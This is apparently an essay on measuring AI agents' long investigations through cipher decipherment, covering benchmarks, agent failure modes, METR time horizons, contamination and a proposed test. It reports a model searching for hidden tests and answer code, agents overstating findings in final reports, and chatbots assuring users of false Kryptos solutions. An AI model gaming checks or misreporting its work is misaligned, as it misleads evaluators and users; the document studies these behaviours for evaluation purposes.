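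Training experiments provide some evidence for transfer. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their path-drawing games and then tried it on four outside tests of discovery. Its scores rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The gain was 4.8 points on invented ciphers and 2.3 on choosing informative experiments. Gains on physics problems and on looking for evidence against one's own hypothesis were less certain. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve even on the games it was trained on. The training also used puzzles rather than ciphers, so these results don't show whether skill at ciphers transfers to research, as a decipherment test would require.

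Scores on such a test also need to predict scores on other tasks. Training on one task may improve performance on another even if scores on the first don't predict scores on the second. *ExplorationBench* ranked ten systems in two invented worlds, a programming language and a system of formal logic. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One might have expected closer agreement, since both worlds used the same procedure.

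However, with only ten systems, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with anything from a weak negative relation to a strong positive one. Separate runs of one system also differed by up to 73.3 percentage points, and noise of that kind lowers a correlation. The result is a reason not to assume that skills transfer, but it doesn't show that they fail to.

As of early December 2026, we had found no study comparing the same agents on historical ciphers and on other long investigations. Until there is one, a good result on decipherment is most relevant to similar work, such as reconstructing events from a fixed set of records, and is much weaker evidence about running a laboratory. Separate results for each of the six skills should also be a better guide to performance on a new task than the total, because a tester can focus on the skills that task needs.

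## How do AI agents lose the thread in long tasks?

Hint experiments reveal little about how well agents keep track of their findings, because nearly all the hints help agents find a rule. The logs of long runs are more informative, because agents can reach the same wrong answer through quite different failures, and many of these failures leave traces in the logs.

### Seven failures and their signs

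Suppose an agent is working through a bundle of letters written in the number cipher from the first section, in which 11 stands for A.

| Failure | Possible sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Forgetting a result | The agent works out from scratch that 11 is A, which it had established 200 steps earlier |
| Contradicting a result | It reads 11 as A in one letter and as I in another, without withdrawing either value |
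| Repeating a refuted attempt | It runs the same solver on the same transcription, with the same language and settings |
| Lock-in | It finds a separate excuse for each bad reading and never questions the key |
| Drifting to another goal | It researches the supposed writer's life while most symbols still have no value |
| Stopping early | It submits a key without trying it on a letter that it has already transcribed |
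| Reporting more than it found | Its report gives 60 values as certain, though its notes mark 25 of them as guesses |

Forgetting mainly wastes time, and a forgetful agent may still get the right answer. Contradictions damage the answer itself.

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. Hill climbing repeats one search from many random starting keys, and the Zodiac team succeeded by rerunning old reading orders with better settings. Repeating an attempt is a fault only if nothing has changed that could alter the outcome. An agent may also be right to blame a careless scribe for one odd word. A growing list of excuses is better evidence of lock-in, especially if changing one or two values would make them all unnecessary.

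### Hidden rules in UltraHorizon

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in three invented worlds where they have to discover hidden rules. In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a grid of letters and works out how each letter affects its score or energy. For example, landing on A earns two points if the number of steps so far is a multiple of three, and otherwise loses one point. In Sequence Exploration, the agent enters pairs of five-letter sequences and has to infer the five rules that transform them. In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it breeds creatures with three copies of every gene and must explain how they inherit their size, colour and shell shape.

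Agents had a notebook and could run Python code. Standard runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. The model GLM-4.5 had the longest runs, in the genetics laboratory, which averaged about 208,000 tokens and 433 tool calls.

The 33 human participants averaged 26.52 points out of 100, and the best model averaged 14.33. The size of the gap depends on how the three worlds are weighted. People averaged 25.88 in Mystery Grid, 24.29 in Sequence Exploration and 47.50 in the genetics laboratory. The simple mean of those scores is about 32.6, higher than the published average, probably because fewer people tried the genetics laboratory.

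The five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. No results for newer models on UltraHorizon or a direct successor had turned up by early December 2026. In the path-drawing games described earlier, Claude Opus 5 was still less efficient than people when it had to find the rules itself, but those games are too different from UltraHorizon to show how it would do there.

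Luo and colleagues trace the failures to two root causes. One is in-context locking, their term for an agent getting stuck on its early assumptions or habits. The other is a gap in a basic ability, such as logic, memory or planning. A tester could try to tell them apart by giving a fresh copy of the agent the raw evidence without the earlier reasoning. The copy might succeed if the original agent was locked in, but would probably fail too if the agent lacked the ability.

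One run by DeepSeek-V3 in the genetics laboratory is an example of locking. The agent kept crossing blue creatures with white ones and getting blue and white offspring. After one cross, it wrote that the result "suggest[s]" that neither colour was fully dominant. After the next, it wrote that the result confirmed this, then saved nearly identical notes for dozens of steps. Blue was actually fully dominant over white. The agent had not forgotten anything, and its notes kept reminding it of the mistaken conclusion.

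The statistical evidence for locking is weaker. GLM-4.5's word choice became more predictable during most of each run, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it was getting stuck. But an agent's text also becomes more predictable if it keeps using the same format, or if it has correctly narrowed down the possibilities.

The researchers also tested whether the length of the task or the difficulty of the rules caused the low scores. They varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid and let GLM-4.5 explore without limit. It earned 34.4 per cent of the available points with one rule, 14.1 per cent with two and 5.62 per cent with five. They concluded that length could be the main obstacle.

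However, runs with more rules also have more points available. Multiplying each percentage by the number of rules gives about 0.34 rules found per run when there was one to find, and about 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. This pattern could arise if the agent lost earlier findings as it made new ones, or if it found a single easy rule and then stopped, and only the logs could show which happened.

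Stopping early lowered scores in some cases but not others. When agents could decide when to finish, DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls in the genetics laboratory instead of 71, and its score rose slightly, so the extra experiments had apparently not helped. Qwen3-235B cut its calls in Sequence Exploration from 99 to 25, and its score fell by 6.44 points.

### Settling on one candidate

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of lock-in from work closer to codebreaking. It gave agents compiled programs that encrypt an input with a hidden key. The agents had to name the encryption algorithm, find the key, rewrite the program in Python and recover the one input it would accept. The 432 challenges use 48 standard algorithms.

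Human experts then read six of the runs closely, including successes, failures and cases where the agent got stuck. When the agents noticed a familiar constant or structure, they tended to name a cipher immediately and then keep checking that one. The experts usually narrowed the list of candidates first, then looked for details that would distinguish the rest. For instance, if a program might use either Square or 3-Way, two ciphers with similar structures, they would keep both possibilities open.

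The experts were also better at getting around an obstacle. Some ciphers combine the message with a long stream of key material. A person who recognised this could recover the stream and read the message without identifying the cipher. Agents sometimes kept trying to confirm the cipher's name even when they already had enough information to decrypt the message. Naming the cipher had started as a step towards recovering the message, but it had become their goal.

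Six selected runs can't show how common these habits are, but errors across the whole benchmark fit the experts' account. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly named AES, the best-known modern cipher, 306 times, and GPT-5.2 did so 181 times. An agent working on historical letters might similarly default to simple substitution.

Heavy use of a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, was another warning sign. Runs without it averaged 32.57 points, while those that used it eight or more times averaged 12.53. Chen and colleagues think that the agents had already lost their way and turned to the debugger to compensate. Harder challenges may also have required more debugging, which would produce the same pattern.

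The limits on rounds and tokens explain little of the failure. When the researchers doubled both for three models on ten challenges, the average scores rose by less than two points.

On the 48 challenges that people also attempted, a team of three experts averaged 92.19 points. GPT-5.4, the best model, averaged 47.60, even counting only its best of three attempts at each challenge. But GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, months before the models that solved the historical ciphers that autumn.

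### Overstated results

An agent can keep perfect notes and still misrepresent them in its final report. Decipherment makes some overstatements easier to catch, because a grader can apply the submitted key to the text, but a false account of how the agent found the key is harder to detect. For example, an agent might write that it had ruled out Italian when it had run the solver in Italian only once, on a faulty transcription. A grader would have to compare the report with the log to notice this.

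### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then fits a curve that relates this length to an agent's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

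P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes people, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on a three-hour task and 20 per cent of the time on a 48-hour one.

In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks for an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites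 a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Cheating can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes looked for hidden tests or for source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, as they normally do under METR's rules, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of the three figures robust. In a decipherment, the equivalent would be searching for the grader's key instead of working on the text. An agent that does this may have drifted from its original goal, or it may have been aiming only for a high score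 from the start.

A horizon of a week measures the difficulty of a task by how long people need, not by how long the agent works. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. Kober spent years recording and comparing signs by hand, but an agent with a good transcription could count every pair of signs in one step. A decipherment that took people months could therefore require an agent to remember very little.

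METR doesn't treat a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them at the same time. In its typical long task, each repair to a complex system exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this standard, fifty letters in unrelated ciphers are fifty tasks, while fifty in the same cipher could be one long task if deciphering each letter led the solver to revise the shared key.

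It would be hard to put historical ciphers on METR's scale. Nobody has timed people on Marmont's letter, for example, and the 51 years between the Zodiac Killer's message and its solution don't measure working time. Most people who try a famous cipher also fail, while METR's human times come from successes. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time hardly changed.

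The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

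An agent's time horizon also depends on the type of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. An agent's software horizon could therefore be a very bad guide to its performance on photographs of old letters.

Agents also struggle with tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that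 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons estimated using METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Decipherment involves both verifiable work and judgement, since a program can check a proposed key but can't easily determine which archive to search next.

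### What recovery is worth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and attributed its growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

Suppose each step of an investigation has a 0.5 per cent chance of an error that will ruin the result unless the agent catches it.

1. If the agent never catches an error, its chance of completing 200 steps successfully is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.
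2. If it catches and repairs four errors in five, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.1 per cent per step. Its chance of success is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

Recovery also lets the agent manage tasks about five times as long. With recovery, its chance of success falls to one half after about 693 steps instead of about 138.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, and that neither an error at one step nor a failure to catch it affects any other step. On similar assumptions, a second review would catch four in five of the errors that the first missed. Only one error in 25 would remain after both reviews, and the agent would succeed about 96 per cent of the time.

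Lock-in breaks this assumption. If an agent has swapped A and I and blames the scribe for ILLAES, it will probably blame the scribe for SIAL too. If the second review relies on the same wrong belief, it will miss the same errors, and the success rate will stay at 82 per cent however many times the agent reviews its work. Codebreakers who repeated a search under a wrong assumption had a similar problem.

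Dependence between errors doesn't always lower the success rate. Suppose an agent gets locked in on one run in five and catches none of its errors there, but catches every error on the other four. Over many runs it still catches four errors in five, yet it succeeds about 87 per cent of the time, because its failures are concentrated in a few runs. Restarting those runs would help this agent a lot. A tester who knew only the average recovery rate could not tell this agent from one that misses one error in five on every run.

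Mistakes in real decipherments are also easier to recover from than the calculation implies. A wrong value for a rare symbol may spoil only one word, and later text often exposes the error. Misidentifying the cipher type is far more serious, because every later search will fail.

### Notes, summaries and teams

An agent's apparent memory depends partly on its harness. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, so the harness needs a rule for handling runs that exceed it. In UltraHorizon, the harness kept only the instructions and the latest 200 messages. Some of GLM-4.5's long runs averaged more than 350 tool calls, so much of the early evidence was gone by the end. An agent that then repeated an old experiment might have had no way of knowing about the first one.

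Luo and colleagues also tried a harness that cleared everything except the instructions when the history had nearly filled the context window, then prompted the agent to read its own notes. They report that this worked better than just allowing more steps. It also changed the test, because success now depended on whether the agent had written down what it would need later. Ventris had a comparable task when he wrote his Work Notes, though he could also remember his earlier work.

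Summaries can introduce errors. If an agent writes "11 is probably A, from one word" and a summary shortens this to "11 = A", the agent may later defend the guess as if it were established. A tester who saw only the later steps would call this lock-in, but it happened because the summary dropped "probably". The fault is the agent's if it wrote the summary, and the harness's if a separate program did.

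*CREBench* shows how much a harness can affect a model's results. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 48 of their hardest challenges with three harnesses. It recovered the hidden input in 39.6 per cent of cases with their own harness, 52.1 per cent with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and 33.3 per cent with D-CIPHER (a team of agents designed for hacking challenges). The paper is inconsistent about whether each had one attempt or three, so the exact differences are uncertain.

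Codex had an advantage in memory because only it could keep the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. It also made it easier for the model to check its work. On one challenge, GPT-5.4 correctly suspected the same part of its program in both single-agent systems, Codex and the researchers' harness. In the harness, it kept revising the code but learned only that the output was still wrong. In Codex, it printed the intermediate values, found the error and solved the challenge. A tester who saw only the harness log might have concluded that the model could not recover from its mistakes.

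Teams of agents complicate the measurement further, because a coordinator could give each agent a different cipher type to investigate. The team would then keep several candidates open even if every agent was locked in to its own, and the result would depend largely on how fairly the coordinator compared their evidence. A reviewer that sees the ciphertext but not the earlier reasoning might also notice a bad assumption. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model, it may well favour the same familiar candidates.

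Dividing up the work can also make the task shorter in METR's sense. If ten agents each test one language and report back, none of them has to remember much. The team faces a long investigation only if the agents' findings affect one another, as when one agent works out a symbol's value in one letter and another agent has to change its reading of the next letter as a result.

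## Can a test be fair if the model has already read the answer?

Contamination can make even a detailed log misleading, because a model that remembers how Ventris solved Linear B doesn't have to keep track of a long investigation of its own. To interpret a good result, a tester needs to know what the model had already read about the case and how much that helped.

### Four kinds of contamination

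A model can know four different things about an old decipherment.

- **The solution.** For Linear B, this is the table of sign values, in which 08 is a, 73 is mi, and so on. A model that remembers the table can read a tablet it has never seen.
- **The plaintext.** A model may have read a translation or transcription of one tablet without knowing the table. If it matches ti-ri-po-de to the four signs on the tripod tablet, it gets four values but learns nothing about signs that don't occur there.
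- **The history of the solution.** A model that knows the language was Greek, and that Cretan place names came first, can skip the twelve years Ventris spent on Etruscan without remembering a single sign value.
- **General method.** A total of about 89 signs suggests a syllabary, and changing word endings can show which signs share a consonant.

Matching a known plaintext to its ciphertext can still take work. In 2020 Tomokiyo posted a Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552 with its decipherment, but he couldn't tell which symbols stood for which letters. According to Cryptiana, he worked that out only in October 2025, after noticing that two pairs of repeated symbols seemed to match repeated syllables in the decipherment.

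An agent can fairly know general methods of decipherment if the test is meant to show whether it can sustain a long investigation. Ventris had Kober's articles, and an agent without them would spend its time reinventing her technique. But if the test is meant to show whether an AI could have invented that technique, having read about it spoils the test. General methods are also hard to separate from the history of particular decipherments. For example, looking for place names is now standard advice, but in 1952 it was the step that solved Linear B.

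### Kryptos K4

K4, the fourth passage of Jim Sanborn's 1990 sculpture Kryptos, shows how someone can have the plaintext without the solution. According to Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked*, at least three separate efforts solved the first three passages in the 1990s. Two of those passages use a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount set by a repeating keyword, and the third uses a transposition, which rearranges the letters. Sanborn released clues to K4 over the years, including the words BERLIN, CLOCK and NORTHEAST and their positions, but it remains unsolved.

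In August 2025 he announced that he would auction the solution. The auction notice mentioned coding charts in the Smithsonian's archives. Jarett Kobek, a novelist in Los Angeles, noticed this and asked Richard Byrne, a playwright in Washington with long experience of archives, to look there.

Maren and Escoria interviewed both men for *Kryptos K4 Uncovered* (2025). Kobek had sent Byrne a list of folders, with the one that turned out to matter at the end because its catalogue description looked unpromising. Byrne photographed it anyway on 2 September, since the catalogue often didn't show what a folder contained. About 33 images in, Kobek saw the words "Berlin clock" on a piece of paper made of cut-up scraps. He typed out the text and found that the known words were in the right positions. Another image held the rest of the text. According to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a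 custodire la soluzione* (2026), Sanborn had used the scraps to show CIA officials that his messages contained nothing improper.

Kobek says there is "no way on earth that this is a cryptographic solve". *Part Four of The Kryptos Sculpture* (Schneier, 2025) also credits research rather than cryptanalysis. The two men told Sanborn what they had found, refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement and promised not to publish the text. But Kobek did read it over the phone to a New York Times journalist, The Durango Herald reports.

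The auction went ahead in November and raised $963,000. In June 2026 the buyer was revealed to be Paradigm, an investment company, which has arranged not to know the answer either. Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* explains the procedure. Sanborn typed the plaintext into a new computer, which converted it to a hash, a string that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. A Google service combined the hash with a secret key to produce a tag, and Paradigm wiped the computer. A guess is correct if it produces the same tag. Every guess has to go through Paradigm's website and costs a dollar. If the company had published the hash, people could have tested guesses on their own computers for almost nothing.

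The public can therefore check a proposed answer to K4 without having access to the solution. The method of encryption is also secret, and the Smithsonian has withdrawn the papers.

The people who sent Sanborn AI-generated solutions were often very sure of them. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (March 2025) quoted him complaining that they were "totally convinced that they cracked Kryptos during breakfast". Gizmodo's *Chatbots Convinced Idiots They Cracked the Code on a Sculpture* quotes one who claimed to have done in three hours what the NSA could not do in 35 years. According to Sanborn, none had come close. Paradigm wrote in June 2026 that AI-assisted attempts had increased sharply and none had succeeded, possibly because solvers cannot tell whether their tools are improving.

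A well-known false solution can help a tester detect copying, because an agent that submits the same mistake has probably copied it. One example is the incorrect text that AFIO published as a solution to Armstrong's letter of 1808.

### When does finding the answer count?

Kobek and Byrne did investigative work. Kobek reasoned that cryptanalysis might never solve K4, because much faster computers had not helped since the 1990s. The papers had been at the Smithsonian for about eighteen months, and apparently nobody else had looked there for K4. Byrne disregarded a misleading catalogue, and Kobek checked the find against the published clues. A historian who wanted the text of K4 would call this a success. But it doesn't show whether they could break a cipher, and it wasn't a long investigation either, since they emailed Sanborn the text the day after Byrne's visit.

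Searching for documents doesn't always invalidate a test. As Jaff describes, most of the puzzle of Urquhart's numbers was noticing that the petitions held the key, and Ryabov reconstructed the French cipher of 1574 from notes in the margin of another letter. These solvers still had to apply the evidence they found to unread text, whereas Kobek and Byrne found the plaintext itself.

A tester can tell the difference by asking for a key and trying it on another message. Sanborn made a companion to K4 called K5, whose ciphertext Paradigm plans to release. Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released* reports that K5 has 97 letters, like K4, and that the two share some coded words in the same positions. Someone who had only K4's plaintext could read only those words in K5, but someone who knew how K4 worked might get further if Sanborn used a similar method for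 both.

K4 would be a poor test item. Richard Bean, who worked on the Playfair challenges, suspects that encryption errors make it an unfair challenge, and Tomokiyo thinks he may be right. If he is, we would learn little about an agent from its failure. Paradigm's checker also gives no partial credit, so it treats a solution with one wrong letter the same as nonsense.

### Seven remedies

Testers have several ways of keeping a model from using what it has read. Each has a cost.

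| Remedy | What the model may still know | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished archival cipher | Related letters and ciphers | Often a confirmed answer |
| Fresh encryption of an obscure text | The text, if someone has digitised it | The accidents of a real archive |
| Disguised real language | The whole language, once it breaks the disguise | Links to related languages |
| Invented language and script | General facts about languages and writing | Real historical evidence |
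| Altered famous case | The route to the original solution | Historical accuracy |
| Offline run | Everything in its training data | The search for sources |
| Date-limited model | Anything that leaked past the date | Most of the ability of current models |

### Archives and fresh ciphers

The DECODE database and the archives behind it can supply ciphers with no published solution. A letter whose key survives in an archive but has never been published is a better choice than a cipher nobody has solved, because the tester knows a solution is possible and has an answer to mark against. The tester can keep the key and give the agent only the letter.

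Even then, the key may already be public as the key to a different set of letters. In March 2026, while studying coded letters to the King of Poland, the future Henry III of France, Tomokiyo realised that they used a cipher he had already reconstructed, that of a French ambassador to Constantinople. A tester who had picked one of those letters as a text with no known key would have been wrong, and an agent familiar with the earlier reconstruction might have noticed before the tester did.

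Encrypting a new text for the test solves the marking problem because the tester chooses the key. For example, Matthew Brown solved Tomokiyo's February 2026 challenge by trying long dictionary words to get fragments and then extending them by hand, and Tomokiyo could confirm the result at once.

If the tester encrypts a page from a forgotten memoir that a library scanned years ago, the model may have already read the plaintext. An agent that deciphers one line may then remember the next and work out the remaining symbols by matching them to the remembered text. A letter that nobody has digitised would be safer, as would a text written for the test. The tester would also have to add the kinds of mistakes a human scribe makes, since a cipher generated without errors lacks the irregularities that delayed the solvers of the Zodiac Killer's second cipher.

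### Rashid's disguised languages

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn a language from materials in a prompt, such as a word list and a few translated sentences. Truly rare languages have few texts and few experts to judge the results, so *RASHID* encrypts well-documented languages instead, replacing each letter with another throughout so that they look new.

The team disguised ten languages in this way. Spanish became "Serra", in which "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") reads "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó". The disguise replaces vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, so the words look pronounceable. The model gets a Serra text, along with the language's invented name and various aids, and has to translate the text.

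To check whether the disguise worked, Bafna and colleagues took 150 inputs from five of the languages: Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language and the type of cipher, then decipher the text and translate it.

The model consistently guessed that Hindi, French, Turkish and Telugu were English, apart from some random guesses such as Nepali for Hindi. It often identified Polish correctly, but its deciphered text still scored below 5 for every language on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many word sequences match the correct text. The model often tried to translate the supplied word meanings back into the language it had guessed, instead of working on the letters.

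Being told to decipher also slightly lowered the quality of its English translations. They averaged 36 on chrF, which compares sequences of letters, versus 42 with the same aids but no instruction to decipher. GPT-5.1 scored 61 on the undisguised languages.

Bafna and colleagues conclude that models are "far from capable" of undoing such a cipher, but say that a model with suitable training, more data, more specific instructions or a different set-up might succeed. I think a current agent that can run code would probably succeed, because the cipher is a simple substitution.

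With 5 vowels and 21 consonants, there are 5! × 21! possible keys, or about 72 bits. That is 16 bits fewer than for an ordinary substitution, because the solver knows which symbols are vowels. If Spanish is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is about 23 letters, although accented letters raise it somewhat. A sample Spanish prompt from the study contains an 87-letter sentence to translate, with the spaces and punctuation left in place.

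The aids in that prompt give away even more. They describe Serra as a newly discovered Romance language and include these word meanings:

- *difó* means "came" or "wine"
- *ñi* means "my"
- *golñífó* means "brother"

In Spanish, *vino* means both "came" and "wine". If *difó* is *vino*, then *ñi* fits *mi* and *golñífó* fits *hermano*, and the solver has nine letters without counting anything. The decipherment test didn't include Spanish among its five languages, but its prompts included the same kinds of aid.

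GPT-5.1's failure on the Rashid test is evidence about only one model in one set-up. GPT-6 Astra has since solved the letter to Marmont, as The Straits Times reported, and that was a far harder problem. That a newer model would do better on the Rashid test remains a prediction, because no repeat of the test with one had turned up by early December 2026.

A stronger cipher would not easily fix the problem. Rashid works because the disguise preserves word endings, repeated words and word order, which a learner needs to understand the language. A codebreaker can use the same regularities. Homophones would hide them from the codebreaker but would also give the same word many spellings, so the result would no longer resemble a natural language.

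The disguise suits experiments in which the model accepts the new language as real, as Bafna and colleagues found GPT-5.1 did. It is less suited to simulating an undeciphered script when the agent's task is to decipher it. Once the agent recognises the substitution, it is working with a text in French or Turkish and no longer faces the hardest part of an unknown language.

### Inventing, altering and disconnecting

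An invented language has no published translation and no original to recover. But its designer may unconsciously make it too regular or too much like English. It also has no outside texts that mention its towns, as Homer's poems mention real ones, unless the designer writes some.

Altering a famous case takes less work. A tester might renumber the signs of Linear B and replace Knossos and Amnisos with invented towns. This would stop a model from looking up sign 08. But the model could still recognise palace accounts in a script of about 89 signs, look for place names and try Greek. To prevent this, the tester would also have to change the language, which would mean changing most of the spellings and endings.

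Altered cases are more useful for detecting contamination than for preventing it. If a tester changes the tablets to record a different language and the agent still reads them as Greek, it is probably relying on memory. The same is probably true of an agent that solves the original but fails an equally difficult altered version, though the tester would need several such pairs to be confident that the difficulty was equal.

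Running an agent offline keeps it from finding a posted solution, but doesn't affect what it learned in training. It also removes the decision about where to look, which was the main thing Kobek and Byrne got right. A tester could leave some of that decision to the agent by giving it a large closed collection of documents, after checking that the collection contains no copy of the answer.

### Models that stop at a date

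Researchers have recently begun to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Such a model should never have read that Linear B records Greek. A tester could give it Evans's tablets, Kober's articles and Bennett's sign list, and see what it could work out from them.

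Levine and colleagues call models of this type "contamination-free by construction", but some contamination got into talkie. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The released model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Later facts can get into the training data through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Modern programs that transcribe page images sometimes insert modern facts too. Training a model to hold a conversation adds another risk when it relies on modern models. Levine and colleagues, for example, used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to chat with it.

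Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to close this last gap in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. When they taught it to follow instructions, they allowed only responses that used words from an old source passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, which people then reviewed.

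They also built a test for leaks from 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. One part measures how surprising a model finds the description of each event, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, so a ten-byte text to which a model gives a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits of surprise, or 1 bit per byte. Surprise should be higher for an event the model has never read about. It did rise for the date-limited models after their cutoff dates, while it stayed comparatively flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. A second part of the test asks models to explain events and give the year. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later text leaked into its training data.

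A decipherment tester could adapt the surprise measure to ordinary models by comparing the true plaintext's score with the scores of unpublished letters by the same writer. If the plaintext scored far lower, the model might have read it before, though a low score could also come from a plaintext full of stock phrases. The tester would need access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

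General tests for leaks can miss the one fact that matters. A footnote saying that the Cretan tablets are in Greek would ruin a Linear B test without noticeably changing how well a model predicts twentieth-century text on average. Asking the model which language the tablets are in helps, but a correct answer could be a lucky guess. Several correct sign values would be much stronger evidence of a leak.

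The larger problem is that these models are less capable. In a programming test, talkie solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one cipher problem, it was given a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function to reverse this by changing a plus sign to a minus. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, a small fraction of Ventris's 176 pages of Work Notes. On an easy multiple-choice science test, TypewriterLM scored 43.3 per cent and talkie 55.8, against 77.4 for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model.

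*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, shows the same trade-off. When models wrote their own answers, the conversational version of talkie scored 87.7 for fidelity to the right date, compared with 13.8 for the modern Qwen2.5 72B. On knowledge, talkie scored 22.6 and Qwen scored 50.2. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026 and estimated that enough old text exists to train one that matches the original ChatGPT. Even a model at that level would be far weaker than the agents that testers want to evaluate on long investigations.

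A tester can get some of the same benefit from an ordinary model by choosing a cipher solved after the model's training data ended. Perwich's letter would work for a model trained before September 2025. But as Luo and colleagues note, a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one. Each cipher is also useful only briefly, because the next model may have been trained on the solution.

### Why secret tests wear out

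Keeping a test secret delays contamination but doesn't prevent it. A tester who runs a commercial model usually has to send the ciphertext to the company that operates it. If the agent succeeds, the company's servers have also handled the plaintext and the key. Solvers also like to publish their work, and an account of how one agent found the rule gives the next agent both the rule and the steps that led to it.

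Repeated use can make a test's scores misleading even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same ten secret ciphers, and every version has an even chance of solving each one. There is about a 68 per cent chance that at least one version will solve eight or more. If the developer keeps that version and reports its score, that version will look much better than the others, but it should average five on ten new ciphers.

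Paradigm has published ten new puzzles in the style of Kryptos so that people can find out whether their tools are improving. Paradigm's *CTF Challenge* allows unlimited attempts and offers $1,000 to the first person to solve each puzzle. Unlike K4, these puzzles give developers feedback, but once a solution circulates, a model that later solves that puzzle may only have read the answer.

A program that generates ciphers can replace them as fast as testers use them. It can choose a new text, key and set of scribal errors for each run, and the tester always has the answer. The text has to change along with the key. Rashid's method could instantly re-encipher the same Spanish sentence, but an agent that had already deciphered the sentence might recognise it from its word lengths.

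Agents can also learn patterns in how the generator makes ciphers. If the generator always makes one symbol in twenty a null and never uses transposition, an agent that has practised on its ciphers will know what to expect from the next one without investigating. The tester should therefore vary those patterns and keep some types of cipher out of every practice set.

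## How could a decipherment test be built and scored?

This section proposes a new test, which nobody has run. A tester invents a script, a language and a palace archive, then releases the archive's tablets to the agent in six batches. After each batch, the tester measures how much better or worse the agent continues from its own notes than from a correct set of notes. Most parts of the design have precedents in existing tests of AI agents.

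### An invented archive

The script has 80 signs. Five stand for single vowels, and the other 75 each stand for one of 15 consonants followed by one of those vowels. Numerals and small pictures of goods appear beside the words, as on the Linear B tablets. A program generates the language, including its stems, endings and names, so no model can have read a translation.

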